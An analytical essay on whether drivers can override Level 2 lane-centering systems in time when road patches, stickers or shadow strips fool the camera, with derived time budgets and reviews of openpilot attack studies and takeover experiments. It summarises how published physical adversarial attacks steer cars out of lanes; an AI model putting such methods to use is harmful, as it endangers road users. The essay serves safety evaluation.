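# Driver takeover as a safeguard against attacks on lane-keeping perception

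## The claim that the driver can always override

Lane centering continuously steers a car to the middle of the lane its camera detects. Carmakers usually pair it with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed or a set gap to the car in front. Together they form a Level 2 driver-assistance system, which controls both steering and speed while the driver must supervise at all times. The label comes from J3016, a scale of driving automation published by the engineering body SAE International, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that needs no driver anywhere). Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and comma.ai's open-source openpilot are all Level 2 systems.

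Security researchers have shown that stickers or patches on a road can make a lane-keeping system steer the car out of its lane. Manufacturers usually answer that an attentive driver can override the steering at any time. This claim matters because the driver is the main safeguard these cars have when the camera misreads the lane.

### How lane centering works

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) describe the typical lane-keeping design in three steps. First, a neural network finds points along the lane lines in the road-surface part of the front camera's image, and software fits curves through them. Next, a controller plots a desired path, normally midway between the lane lines, and calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. Last, the steering motor carries out the command, up to a cap on how far the angle may change at each control step. In openpilot, which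 they used in their experiments, the cap was 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second.

Because of the cap, one bad camera frame hardly moves the car. Sato and colleagues calculate that if the controller suddenly commanded a 90-degree turn, the steering could change by only 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrived, which at 45 mph would shift the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. An error has to persist over many frames, while the steering angle builds up, to carry the car out of its lane. So there is always some delay between the start of the error and the harm, and the driver has to take over within that time to prevent it.

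A perception attack is a deliberate change to what the camera sees, such as a patch on the road, that makes the system misread the lane. The controller then plans a path between the false lines, and the motor follows it. These steps work correctly and no component has broken, so the car may have no fault to report. The real lane lines can still be clear to a person.

### What Level 2 asks of the driver

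According to SAE International's chart of driving automation levels (*SAE Update*, 2022), a person using Level 2 features is driving, even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. That person "must constantly supervise" and steer, brake or accelerate as safety requires.

European law follows the same idea. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) regulation for approving Level 2 systems, makes drivers permanently responsible for controlling the vehicle and for monitoring both the road and the system. A system may let the driver disengage from the driving task only at Levels 3 to 5, where the automation can manage every situation reasonably expected within the conditions it was built for. UNECE also defines "driver override" as any action by which the driver temporarily intervenes through the brake, transmission, accelerator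 or steering.

Tesla's instructions to owners are stricter still. The manual's chapter on *Autosteer*, the company's name for its lane centering, requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and always be ready to act immediately. For older cars, Tesla adds: "Never depend on Autosteer to determine an appropriate driving path." Autosteer's function is to determine a driving path, but at Level 2 the driver must continually check that path and decide whether to accept it.

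The hands-on requirement may be relaxed. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists an April 2026 proposal to amend the UN regulation so that systems could omit requests to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. A driver with free hands would have to supervise the system just as closely but would be slightly less ready to intervene.

### What manufacturers have claimed

The best-known statement of the override claim was made in response to a road test. Keen Security Lab, a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, placed small stickers on the ground at an intersection and drove a Tesla Model S across with Autosteer on. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that the car mistook the stickers for a continuation of its lane and steered into the oncoming lane. The team concluded that the driving decision had been based only on what the camera recognised as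 lane lines. It also tried to stop the car from detecting a real lane line, but judged that a driver would notice the markings this required. In its account of the intersection test, the team did not state how long a driver would have had to respond.

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's reply in a post of the same name. Tesla wrote that the finding was "not a real-world concern" because "a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time" with the steering wheel or brakes, and should be prepared to do so at all times. In the version it emailed to journalists, reproduced in Packet Storm's *Researchers Trick Tesla Autopilot Into Steering Into Oncoming Traffic*, Tesla called it "not a realistic concern" for the same reason. In both versions, Tesla also points out that the researchers had altered the road artificially, but its reason for dismissing the concern is that the driver can override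 Autopilot.

Tesla has held to this position since. In a letter to US lawmakers, reported in Insurance Journal's *Tesla Tells U.S. Lawmakers Autopilot Requires ‘Constant Monitoring’* (2022), the company argued that measuring torque on the steering wheel helps ensure that drivers stay attentive. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey called the letter "evasion and deflection". In December 2023, Tesla responded to a Washington Post article about fatal crashes with a defence that is now on its website as *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024). In it, Tesla says that "the driver is in control of the vehicle at all times", has agreed to monitor the assistance, and "can disengage anytime".

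Other carmakers describe the driver's duty similarly, but usually draw less confident conclusions from it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the US carmakers' trade association, accepts that a Level 2 driver must pay attention to the surroundings at all times. It concludes that nobody should be able to switch off driver monitoring (which senses the hands, eyes or head to judge whether the driver is supervising) while the Level 2 feature is running.

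The most careful version of this claim comes from comma.ai. Its *Safety* documentation for openpilot calls driver alertness "necessary, but not sufficient". The driver must also be able to retake control immediately with the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. Under the limits comma.ai observes, the car would need 0.9 seconds of maximum steering to move one metre sideways. An earlier comma.ai post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, gives the reason for the limits as "Cars can overpower humans" and adds that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network.

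That last point makes comma.ai's claim considerably stronger than Tesla's. If the limits on steering hold whatever the network outputs, the driver has the same protection against a fooled network as against an ordinary faulty one. But that protection is only enough if 0.9 seconds per metre gives a real person time to react. Sato and colleagues used 2.5 seconds as the average driver's reaction time to a road hazard, and their attack on openpilot succeeded in less than a second on average.

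### The case for the claim

The override claim has a reasonable basis, because Level 2 systems are known to fail in ordinary use. Tesla warns that rain, dirt on a camera and faded lane markings can affect performance, and UNECE accepts that such systems cannot handle every situation. These systems are therefore designed on the expectation that they will sometimes misread a lane and that the driver will deal with it. On this view, a sticker that fools the camera is just one more of the many possible causes of a misread lane.

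Drivers are also used to correcting this kind of drift. They steer against crosswinds, ruts and cambered roads all the time, mostly without thinking about it, and a car drifting towards a line needs the same small movement. The controls for overriding are already under the driver's hands and feet. In Teslas, Autosteer cancels when the driver presses the brake, presses a button on the wheel or takes over the steering. The driver doesn't need to diagnose the fault first, or even know that there has been an attack.

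In the trade outlet FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, says the Keen Lab stickers were neither a software bug nor a hardware limitation but something "more akin to a booby trap". He doubts that anyone could set a proper limit for interventions of this kind. He has a point, because someone willing to sabotage a road can hurt people even in cars with no automation. But the analogy is weaker when the trap affects only the camera. Unlike an oil slick, which endangers every car that crosses it, a patch that only a lane-centering system misreads endangers the people who have switched one on, and it does so through a weakness of the product they bought.

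Tesla's crash counts also appear to support its position, but I would not put much weight on them. For the last quarter of 2022, the company recorded one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in use, against one per 1.40 million miles in Teslas whose drivers were not using it. If drivers routinely failed to catch steering errors, one might expect a higher crash rate with Autopilot in use.

However, the comparison deserves little weight. Tesla intends Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have fewer crashes per mile anyway, and an average over millions of ordinary miles doesn't measure what happens in the few seconds after a car meets a road patch designed to mislead it.

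### "Can override" and "will override in time"

Tesla's 2019 reply says that the driver can override and should be prepared to. The first is a fact about the controls and the second is a duty, and both are true even of a driver who is looking at a phone. The ability to override keeps the car in its lane only if the driver uses it soon enough. UNECE defines controllability as the likelihood that someone can avoid harm once a hazardous condition occurs, which suits this question because it is a measure of probability.

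There is good reason to think that drivers who can override the system will not always do so. UNECE itself warns that drivers tend to trust a better system more and supervise it less closely. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, makes the same point in *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road*, and adds that the problem persists even among drivers who understand the system's limits and resolve to concentrate. The essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that supervisors would have to be "superhuman" to react instantly to rare errors.

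Tesla has conceded part of this. On 12 December 2023, one day after first posting its defence of Autopilot, the company filed a defect report with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. The regulator had found that Autopilot's controls on usage were too weak for its high control authority. In the recall notice, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, the company accepts that in certain circumstances Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The recall concerned misuse in general, not road patches, but any override that depends on the driver's attention is limited by how well the system keeps the driver attentive.

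### Four conditions for a successful takeover

For the driver to defeat a perception attack, four things have to be true on the same occasion:

1. The driver is watching when the error begins.
2. The driver notices that the car is steering wrongly.
3. The driver acts within the time budget.
4. The driver brings the car back safely.

A driver can look at the road without paying attention to it. iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles*, a summary of an international technical specification on Level 2 drivers, divides "driver readiness" into availability, engagement in the driving task and the intention to intervene. Sensors can check some of this, but UNECE acknowledges that driver monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged.

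Drivers will find it harder to notice a failure caused by an attack than many ordinary faults, because an attack typically causes a silent failure, meaning an error by the automation with no alert to the driver. A system that detects a problem can issue a takeover request, which alerts the driver to resume control. Without one, the driver must judge from the movement of the car and the wheel, and small movements are ambiguous. According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer sometimes follows a path offset from the centre of the lane, so a driver who sees the car edge to one side may reasonably wait before intervening. The instrument display may not help either, because it shows the lane that the system has detected, which would presumably be the wrong one after a successful attack.

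Takeover time runs from a takeover request to the driver's first control action. A silent failure has no request, so response time runs from the start of the error and includes the time the driver takes to notice it. A short takeover time in an experiment with a loud alarm is therefore not evidence that drivers would respond quickly to an error caused by a patch on the road.

The time budget is the longest a driver can take to respond and still keep the car short of a stated limit, such as the lane line or a barrier. It is shorter than the time to lane crossing (how long an uncorrected car takes to cross the lane boundary) because the car keeps drifting after the driver starts to steer. According to Sato and colleagues, a centred car leaves a typical US highway lane when its lateral deviation (its sideways distance from its intended path) reaches 0.735 metres. Suppose, for illustration, that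 the car is moving sideways at 0.6 metres per second when the driver begins to steer, and that the correction stops this movement evenly over one second. The car travels another 0.3 metres in that second, about two fifths of the available room, so a driver who starts steering just before the line will still cross it.

Pressing the brake cancels Autosteer but does not turn the car, which by then is pointing towards the next lane or the verge. The driver still has to steer back by the right amount, and a startled driver who steers too hard can leave the lane on the other side.

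Takeover succeeds only if all four conditions hold, so its probability is the product of each condition's probability given that the earlier ones were met. As an illustration, suppose each of these probabilities were 90%. Takeover would then succeed about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so a driver who is fairly reliable at every step can be rather unreliable overall. An attacker can also choose the location, and a patch just before a bend or beside a concrete barrier leaves less room for a late correction than one on an average stretch of road.

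## How much time an attack leaves

The time a driver has to take over depends on how sharply the attack turns the car, how fast the car is going, how much room lies beside it and how hard the driver steers back. A short calculation connects these four quantities for the simplest attack, in which the lane-centering system suddenly detects a nonexistent bend on a straight road and steers along it at a constant curvature.

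### Deriving the budget

Curvature, written k, is one divided by the radius of the curve, so k = 0.002 per metre is a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres. A car that follows such a bend at speed v accelerates sideways at

a = k·v²

If the car starts in the middle of its lane and parallel to it, its lateral deviation after t seconds is

y = ½·a·t²

Putting a limit Y in place of y and solving for t gives the time an uncorrected car takes to reach that limit:

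t = √(2Y / a) = (1/v)·√(2Y / k)

Doubling the speed therefore halves the time but doesn't change the distance the car travels along the road. With k = 0.002 and the lane line 0.735 metres away, the car touches the line after about 27 metres at any speed.

The driver has to act earlier than that, because after t seconds the car is already moving sideways at a·t. Suppose the driver now steers back hard enough to accelerate the car towards its lane at c. The car needs another (a·t)² / 2c metres before it stops moving outwards. Adding this to the distance it has already drifted gives the furthest point it reaches:

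furthest point = ½·a·t²·(1 + a/c)

Setting the furthest point equal to Y gives the latest response that keeps the car within the limit, which is the time budget:

t = √(2Y / (a·(1 + a/c)))

The term a/c accounts for the sideways speed the car has picked up. The value of c is net, counted after the driver has cancelled the false turn.

### Three speeds

The table uses k = 0.002 per metre and c = 3 m/s², a firm correction of about 0.3 g. In the last column, the car can stray 2.5 metres from its path, as it might on a road with a wide shoulder or an empty neighbouring lane.

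| Speed | Sideways acceleration | Uncorrected car touches the lane line | Latest response that stays in lane | Latest response that stays within 2.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) | 0.31 m/s² | 2.2 s | 2.1 s | 3.8 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 0.80 m/s² | 1.4 s | 1.2 s | 2.2 s |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 1.80 m/s² | 0.9 s | 0.7 s | 1.3 s |

At 12.5 m/s the car picks up so little sideways speed that the driver can wait until it has almost reached the line before correcting. At 30 m/s the driver must start correcting when the car has moved only 0.46 metres, less than two thirds of the way to the line. The time available to the driver therefore shrinks somewhat faster than 1/v as the car's speed v increases.

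Steering harder helps only a little. At 30 m/s, doubling c to 6 m/s² raises the in-lane budget from 0.71 to 0.79 seconds, and halving it to 1.5 m/s² lowers the budget to 0.61 seconds. A driver who starts 0.2 seconds late can't make up the lost time by steering harder.

The same formula gives the distance the car drifts during a given delay. With a response time of 2.5 seconds, the benchmark that Sato and colleagues used, the car in this example drifts 1.1 metres at 12.5 m/s, 3.2 metres at 20 m/s and 9 metres at 30 m/s. At the lowest speed, a mirror and perhaps a wheel cross the line, and at the highest, the car ends up more than two lanes away.

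### What the calculation assumes

The formula leaves out the time a driver needs to turn the wheel to full counter-steer. If the correction builds up evenly over 0.4 seconds, the in-lane budget at 30 m/s drops from 0.71 to about 0.53 seconds.

The example also assumes that the attack reaches full strength instantly, which understates the driver's time. Openpilot prevents this by limiting how quickly the steering can change. Sato and colleagues calculated 0.3 millimetres for a single bad frame, which implies that each frame adds roughly 0.0006 per metre of curvature. At that rate, the attack would take three or four frames, or just under 0.2 seconds, to reach the example's 0.002 per metre. The driver would therefore have about a tenth of a second more than in the example.

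The assumption of a straight road matters more than either of these. On a bend, the system can make a dangerous error by steering straight ahead, and k is then the curvature of the bend. A car that goes straight on at a bend of 100 metres radius at 35 mph touches the lane line in about 0.8 seconds. At the same speed, the table's gentle false curve would take well over 1.5 seconds to bring the car to the line.

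A car is rarely exactly in the middle of its lane. One that is already 0.3 metres towards the line when the attack begins reaches it in 77% of the time a centred car would take. Some false lanes, though, are less dangerous than a false curve. If a patch only makes the lane appear half a metre too far left, the car should move about half a metre left and straighten up, after which its deviation stops growing.

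### What a cap on sideways acceleration changes

Suppose the system can never command more than 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration, whatever the camera detects. With k = 0.002, this cap has no effect below 22 m/s. At 30 m/s it cuts the acceleration from 1.8 to 1 m/s², so the uncorrected car touches the line after 1.2 seconds instead of 0.9. The latest response that keeps the car in its lane moves from 0.7 to about 1.05 seconds, and the latest that keeps it within 2.5 metres moves from 1.3 to 1.9 seconds.

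Above the speed at which the cap takes hold, going faster no longer shortens the time to the line. But an attacker can use a sharper false curve than k = 0.002. At 12.5 m/s, a false curve of 0.0064 per metre would also reach 1 m/s², and the car would touch the line in 1.2 seconds instead of 2.2. The 1/v rule therefore describes an attack of fixed strength. If an attack is strong enough to reach the cap at every speed, the driver has the same amount of time in town as on the motorway.

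Under comma.ai's limits, maximum steering takes 0.9 seconds to move a car one metre sideways, which corresponds to a lateral acceleration of about 2.5 m/s² if the acceleration is constant. A steering error of that strength would carry a centred car to a highway lane line in 0.77 seconds. A driver who can counter-steer at 3 m/s² would have to begin within 0.57 seconds to stay in the lane.

### Measured times on openpilot

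The researchers who timed patch attacks used openpilot, mostly in versions that have since been superseded. The earliest figures come from *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a short preliminary paper. It covers three highway scenarios, two from recorded drives and one from a simulator, each with a patch 3.6 metres wide and 36 metres long. The car deviated by 0.745 metres in 1.3 seconds at 72 km/h, 1.0 second at 105 km/h and 0.9 seconds at 126 km/h.

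These times allow a rough check of the calculation. If each run is treated as a constant curve, the three runs imply a k between 0.0015 and 0.0022 per metre, so the value in the table is realistic for this kind of attack. The times don't quite follow the 1/v rule, though. Going from 72 to 126 km/h should have reduced the time from 1.3 seconds to about 0.74, but the actual time was 0.9.

The limit on steering changes would explain the gap. If the steering wheel is still turning at its maximum rate when the car reaches the line, the sideways acceleration grows throughout the attack, and the deviation grows with the cube of time instead of the square. The time to the line is then proportional to speed to the power of −⅔. Starting from 1.3 seconds at 72 km/h, this predicts 1.0 and 0.9 seconds at the two higher speeds, as the paper reports. Three runs with three different patches are too few to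 prove this explanation, and the close fit may be luck.

The larger study, *Dirty Road Can Attack*, used 40 ten-second clips recorded by human drivers in California, half on highways and half on local roads. Sato and colleagues attacked each clip once to the left and once to the right, making 80 scenarios, each with its own patch. They tested these patches entirely in simulation. A motion model calculated where the car would have gone, and software redrew the camera images to match as the car moved off its path.

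They counted an attack as successful if the car reached a threshold deviation within 2.5 seconds. The threshold was half the difference between the width of the lane and the width of a Toyota RAV4 with its mirrors:

- On highways, with lanes 3.6 metres wide, it was 0.735 metres.
- On local roads, with lanes 2.7 metres wide, it was 0.285 metres.

Between 97.5% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on how faint the pattern on the patch had to be, and the successful ones took an average of 0.886 to 0.903 seconds.

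That average can be misleading because it combines the highway and local-road thresholds, and a car needs much less time to move 0.285 metres than 0.735. It also leaves out the few attacks that failed. In the study's simulator runs at 65 mph, the car reached a barrier beside its lane in 0.97 seconds on average, which is a cleaner figure for highways. It is within a tenth of a second of the simple formula's result for k = 0.002.

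The main tests used openpilot 0.7.0, released in December 2019. Two older versions, whose lane-detection networks had different designs, gave similar average times of 0.92 and 0.94 seconds, but 10% of the attacks failed on one of them. Sato and colleagues could not say whether Tesla's or General Motors' systems shared the weakness, because openpilot was the only production system whose code they could examine. We can't infer from these times how long a driver of a current production car would have. The formula is a better guide if we know the limits on the car's steering.

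### Shadows instead of patches

A newer openpilot, version 0.9.5, was the target for MohajerAnsari, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection*. Their attack needs nothing on the road surface. A canopy or fence beside the road casts a shadow, and slots cut in it let through bright strips of sunlight that the camera mistakes for lane lines. They tried it in a driving simulator, with strips from 10 to 70 metres long and speeds from 10 to 60 mph, in three situations:

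- Bend: the car fails to follow a left turn and leaves the road.
- Oncoming: the car moves across the road into an approaching vehicle.
- Bus station: the car veers off to the right into a bus station.

For each run they calculated the time from the car's first deviation to the hazard. The table lists the situations in which the attack succeeded and left the driver less than 2.5 seconds.

| Speed | 10 m strip | 20 m | 30 m | 40 m | 50 m | 60 m | 70 m |
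|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | none | none | none | none | none | none | none |
| 15 mph | none | bend | bend, oncoming | bend | bend | bend | bend |
| 20 mph | none | bend | bend, oncoming | bend, oncoming | bend | bend | bend |
| 35 mph | none | bend | bend, oncoming | bend, oncoming | all three | all three | all three |
| 60 mph | none | bend | bend | bend | bend, bus station | all three | all three |

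As expected from the calculation, the bend is the easiest case for the attacker, because the car only has to go straight. At 60 mph with a 40-metre strip, the attack left the driver 0.42 seconds, and at 35 mph it left 0.98 seconds. The bus station attack took longer, at 1.59 seconds with a 50-metre strip and 2.23 seconds with a 70-metre strip, both at 35 mph. Higher speeds leave the driver less time but tend to require longer strips. The oncoming collision, for example, worked with a 30-metre strip at 15 to 35 mph but needed a 60-metre strip at 60 mph.

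The individual table entries should be read with some caution. MohajerAnsari and colleagues give a time of 0.55 seconds for the oncoming collision at 60 mph with a 30-metre strip, although their own tables mark that combination as a failed attack. For the bend attack at 10 mph, their separate tables for success and timing both favour the attacker, but the combined table does not. In a later revision, limited to strips of 25 to 35 metres, they report that longer strips leave the driver less time, the reverse of the bus-station figures. Despite these discrepancies, the broad pattern is that drivers have enough time at walking-to-cycling speeds but usually do not at 35 mph and above if the strip is long enough.

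### Touching the line and hitting something

The shadow and patch times have different endpoints. The shadow time ends when the car leaves the road or hits something. In the 80 patch scenarios, the time ends when the car, including its mirrors, reaches the lane line. The tyres are still inside the lane at that point, and a driver could still correct the car's course.

Whether a driver can still avoid a crash after the car reaches the lane line depends on what lies beyond it. In the highway simulation by Sato and colleagues, a concrete barrier stood so close to the lane that the car hit it at a deviation of 0.76 metres, some 2.5 centimetres after touching the line. A driver who took over too late to stay in the lane would therefore also hit the barrier. In their local-road simulation, the car was travelling at 45 mph and hit an oncoming truck after 1.36 seconds, at a deviation of 0.55 metres,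 almost twice the distance to the line. All 200 runs, 100 in each setting, ended in a collision.

On a highway with only other cars alongside, there is more room. Two cars as wide as a RAV4, each centred in a 3.6-metre lane, have 1.47 metres between their mirrors. In the worked example, a driver can avoid touching the neighbouring car by responding within 2.9 seconds at 12.5 m/s, 1.7 seconds at 20 m/s or 1.0 second at 30 m/s. If a driver at 20 m/s responds after 1.5 seconds, the car strays 1.14 metres. That is well over the line, so the attack succeeds by the usual test, but the car still clears a neighbouring car by about 30 centimetres. With the same response time, it would have hit a barrier at the edge of the lane.

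The length of the patch also limits how far the attack can push the car. On a false curve of constant curvature k, the car deviates by ½·k·x² after x metres of road, whatever its speed. With k = 0.002 per metre, it deviates 1.3 metres over 36 metres of road and 2.5 metres over 50. The system may start to steer back once the camera has the true lines in view again, but by the end of a 36-metre false curve the car is pointing about four degrees away from its lane and will keep moving outwards until the system or the driver turns it. Because the camera looks ahead, the stretch of road where the patch affects the steering will not exactly match the patch itself.

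The only test with a real car also put its obstacles just outside the lane. Sato and colleagues fitted openpilot to a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove it at about 28 mph past cardboard boxes on a little-used dead-end road. They simulated the attack by replacing the lane-detection network's output with a sequence recorded from their simulator at the same speed, rather than laying a patch on the road. Despite its automatic emergency braking, the car hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs, five times with its front and five times with its side. It never touched them in ten runs without the attack.

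This result is good evidence that the false lane can affect the steering of an actual car and that the car's other systems may not stop it. It is weaker evidence about drivers, because nobody tried to correct the car during the trials, and 28 mph is the speed in the table that leaves a driver the most time. The trials also did not show a real patch fooling a camera on a moving car. The evidence that a real patch can fool the camera came from a one-twelfth-scale model road, where a printed patch made openpilot call for about 24 degrees of steering to the left when it should have gone almost straight.

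A lane-line success rate of 97.5% or more is therefore not a crash rate. On a wide, empty road, many of those attacks would only frighten the driver. But where an obstacle is very close to the line, the shorter time budget is the right one.

### Abrupt and gradual deviation

Sato and colleagues designed their patches to move the car as fast as possible. Weaker attacks take longer. When they covered only part of the area with separate pieces, each 1.8 by 7.2 metres, the average time to success rose and the success rate fell:

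| Pieces | Success rate | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (whole area) | 100% | 0.89 s |
| 12 | 98.8% | 0.94 s |
| 8 | 93.8% | 1.28 s |
| 6 | 76.3% | 1.63 s |

By the formula, an increase from 0.89 to 1.63 seconds means the false curve was only about 30% as sharp. The averages probably make the weakest patches look faster than they were, because they exclude attacks that needed more than 2.5 seconds, which counted as failures. For the same reason, the study provides little evidence about attackers who are willing to move the car slowly.

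In the calculation, the time to reach a given deviation varies with 1/√k, where k is the curvature of the false curve, so a curve a quarter as sharp takes twice as long. At 30 m/s, reducing k from 0.002 to 0.0005 moves the latest response that keeps the car in its lane from 0.7 to 1.7 seconds, and the latest that keeps it within 2.5 metres from 1.3 to 3.1 seconds. Both times more than double because the car has also built up less sideways speed by the time the driver acts.

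The driver may spend part of that extra time noticing the error. Suppose a driver at 30 m/s notices the drift once the car has moved 0.3 metres. With the sharper curve, this happens after 0.58 seconds and leaves 0.14 seconds to begin steering. With the gentler curve, it happens after 1.15 seconds and leaves 0.53 seconds. The slow attack is therefore easier to defeat if the driver is equally suspicious of both drifts. But if the driver mistakes the gentler drift for ordinary wandering within the lane, and doesn't decide that something is wrong until the car has moved 0.5 metres, only 0.2 seconds remain.

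## How fast a watching driver corrects a steering error

Whether a driver can override an attack in time depends partly on the assumed response time. In the earlier example at 72 km/h, the driver must respond within 2.2 seconds to keep the car within 2.5 metres of its path. Security researchers usually assume a response time of 2.5 seconds, which is too slow. In experiments where the steering goes wrong without warning, response times are mostly closer to 1.3 seconds, at least for drivers who are watching the road, which would leave almost a second to spare.

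The choice of response time matters less for the fastest attacks. The patches that Sato and colleagues designed brought the car to the lane line in about 0.9 seconds, too soon for either driver to stay in the lane. If the attack is slower or there is room beyond the line, the assumed response time can determine whether the driver takes over in time.

### Where the 2.5 seconds comes from

Sato and colleagues took the figure from the California Department of Motor Vehicles' handbook for commercial drivers, which gives an average of 1.75 seconds for a driver to perceive a hazard and another 0.75 to 1 second to act on it. They chose the lowest figure available to avoid overstating their attack. Official UK guidance and the US National Safety Council use 3 seconds.

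All of these times are for braking, but the researchers argue that they also apply to steering when the car steers itself. A driver in an ordinary car steers continuously and brakes only when something happens, while a driver whose car steers itself does both only when something happens. They therefore expect taking the wheel to take about as long as applying the brake.

Drivers respond more slowly when the car is steering. In manual driving, the direction of a driver's gaze guides the hands, but according to *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, this link breaks down when the car takes over the steering. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which a sudden crosswind pushed the car towards the oncoming lane. Drivers steering by hand responded after 0.69 seconds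 on average, while those supervising a Level 2 system took 1.27 seconds.

Supervising therefore nearly doubled the response time, but only to about half of the 2.5 seconds. One reason for the difference is that a braking driver has to move a foot between pedals, while a steering driver may already have a hand on the wheel. A German review of 160 sources, also cited by Paula and colleagues, found that steering responses are 0.1 to 0.2 seconds shorter than braking responses. Even for braking, the review gives only 1.0 to 1.5 seconds for a surprised driver. Safety handbooks have good reason to choose long estimates, since leaving too large a gap does a driver no harm.

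In the crosswind experiment, the standard deviation for supervising drivers was 0.61 seconds, so 2.5 seconds is about two standard deviations above their mean. Sato and colleagues use 2.5 seconds for the average driver, but it is a reasonable figure for a slow driver.

They consider it conservative because drivers come to rely on automation. They cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash 6.2 seconds after Autopilot stopped working, and reports of Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel. But this is evidence that some drivers aren't watching, and they claim that the attack succeeds even against a fully attentive driver. That claim still holds for the fastest patches if the driver responds in 1.27 seconds.

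Security researchers besides MohajerAnsari and colleagues have also used the 2.5-second figure. In *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022), a simulated driver notices any anomaly within a hundredth of a second and then always acts 2.5 seconds later. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) improves on this by testing several reaction times, but acknowledges that a driver model with fixed rules may not capture how people's reaction times vary in emergencies.

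### Times measured after an alarm

Many more studies cover takeover time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on Level 3 systems, which let drivers do something else until the car prompts them to take over. They cite one collection of 520 takeover cases in which the studies' mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

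That average doesn't reliably support the 2.5-second figure, because the clock starts at an alarm, which should make the response faster than after a silent failure. But a driver who has been watching a video must first look up and work out what is happening, and many experiments give drivers so much time that they have no need to hurry. These differences may partly cancel out, but we can't assume that they do.

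*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of mean takeover times from 129 studies, found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request or no request. Handheld devices and visual tasks slowed them down.

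Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover times rise together, so conditions that slow the average driver also make takeover times vary more between drivers. Liang and colleagues report that the distribution usually has a long tail of slow responses. In their presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang point out that collisions come from this tail, which a study's mean does not show. They add that their meta-analysis measured how soon people took over, not how well they then drove.

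### Silent failures in a simulator

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) measured how drivers responded to silent steering failures in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds, aged 20 to 32, sat in a fixed simulator and supervised a car that drove itself at 8 m/s (about 18 mph). The road was 3 metres wide and led into a bend with a radius of 80 metres. They kept their hands loosely on the wheel, which moved with the car.

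Several seconds into each 15-second trial, the software added a constant error to the car's yaw rate (how fast it turns), and the car drifted towards the edge of the road. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. In the most severe failure, the car stopped turning and would have left the road in 2.23 seconds. In the mildest, it would have taken 19.51 seconds. Each driver completed 192 trials, half of them while listening for target letters in a stream of letters, a task that occupies the mind but leaves the eyes free.

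The researchers recorded how much time remained before the car would have left the road when the driver took over. Without the letter task, the average was

time remaining = 0.33 + 0.36 × F

where F is the time to lane crossing at the start of the failure and everything is in seconds. The driver's response time is the rest of F, or 0.64 × F − 0.33. The table applies the published coefficients to the four failures that every driver met repeatedly.

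| Uncorrected car leaves the road after | Mean response | Time remaining | Mean response with letter task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s | 1.2 s |
| 4.68 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s | 2.8 s |
| 7.12 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s | 4.4 s |
| 9.55 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s | 6.0 s |

For every extra second the failure took, drivers took 0.64 seconds longer to react and kept the other 0.36 as extra safety margin. Neither the second column nor the third is constant, so drivers did not have a fixed reaction time or wait until the car was a fixed time from the edge. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers may act once the error they have seen adds up to a certain amount, which takes longer when the error is small. A gradual attack is therefore easier to survive than an abrupt one, but only about a third of the time it adds becomes extra safety margin.

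Drivers who took over later steered harder. Halving the time remaining increased the first turn of the wheel by about 80%, and that turn peaked 0.64 seconds after takeover on average. The letter task delayed takeover by a tenth of a second or slightly more and made the first turn about 12% smaller than it would have been in the same situation without the task.

Mole and colleagues attribute 61% of the wide variation in responses to differences between trials by the same person, and only about 35% to differences between people. Excluding slow drivers would therefore leave most of the variation, because a driver who catches one failure quickly may be slow to catch the next.

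### Why the simulations look worse than the experiment

Drivers left the road in only nine trials, about 0.25% of the total. Yet Mole and colleagues conclude that their model predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. The predicted rates are higher mostly because the model allows for drivers being surprised.

They simulated many hypothetical drivers using the variation they had measured. They counted a takeover as unsafe if less than 0.5 seconds remained before the car would leave the road, because a car that close to the edge is hard to save. For a failure that would take the car off the road in 2 seconds, 1.3% of takeovers were unsafe without the letter task and 4.4% with it. These results are worse than those in the experiment, but unsafe takeovers were still a small minority.

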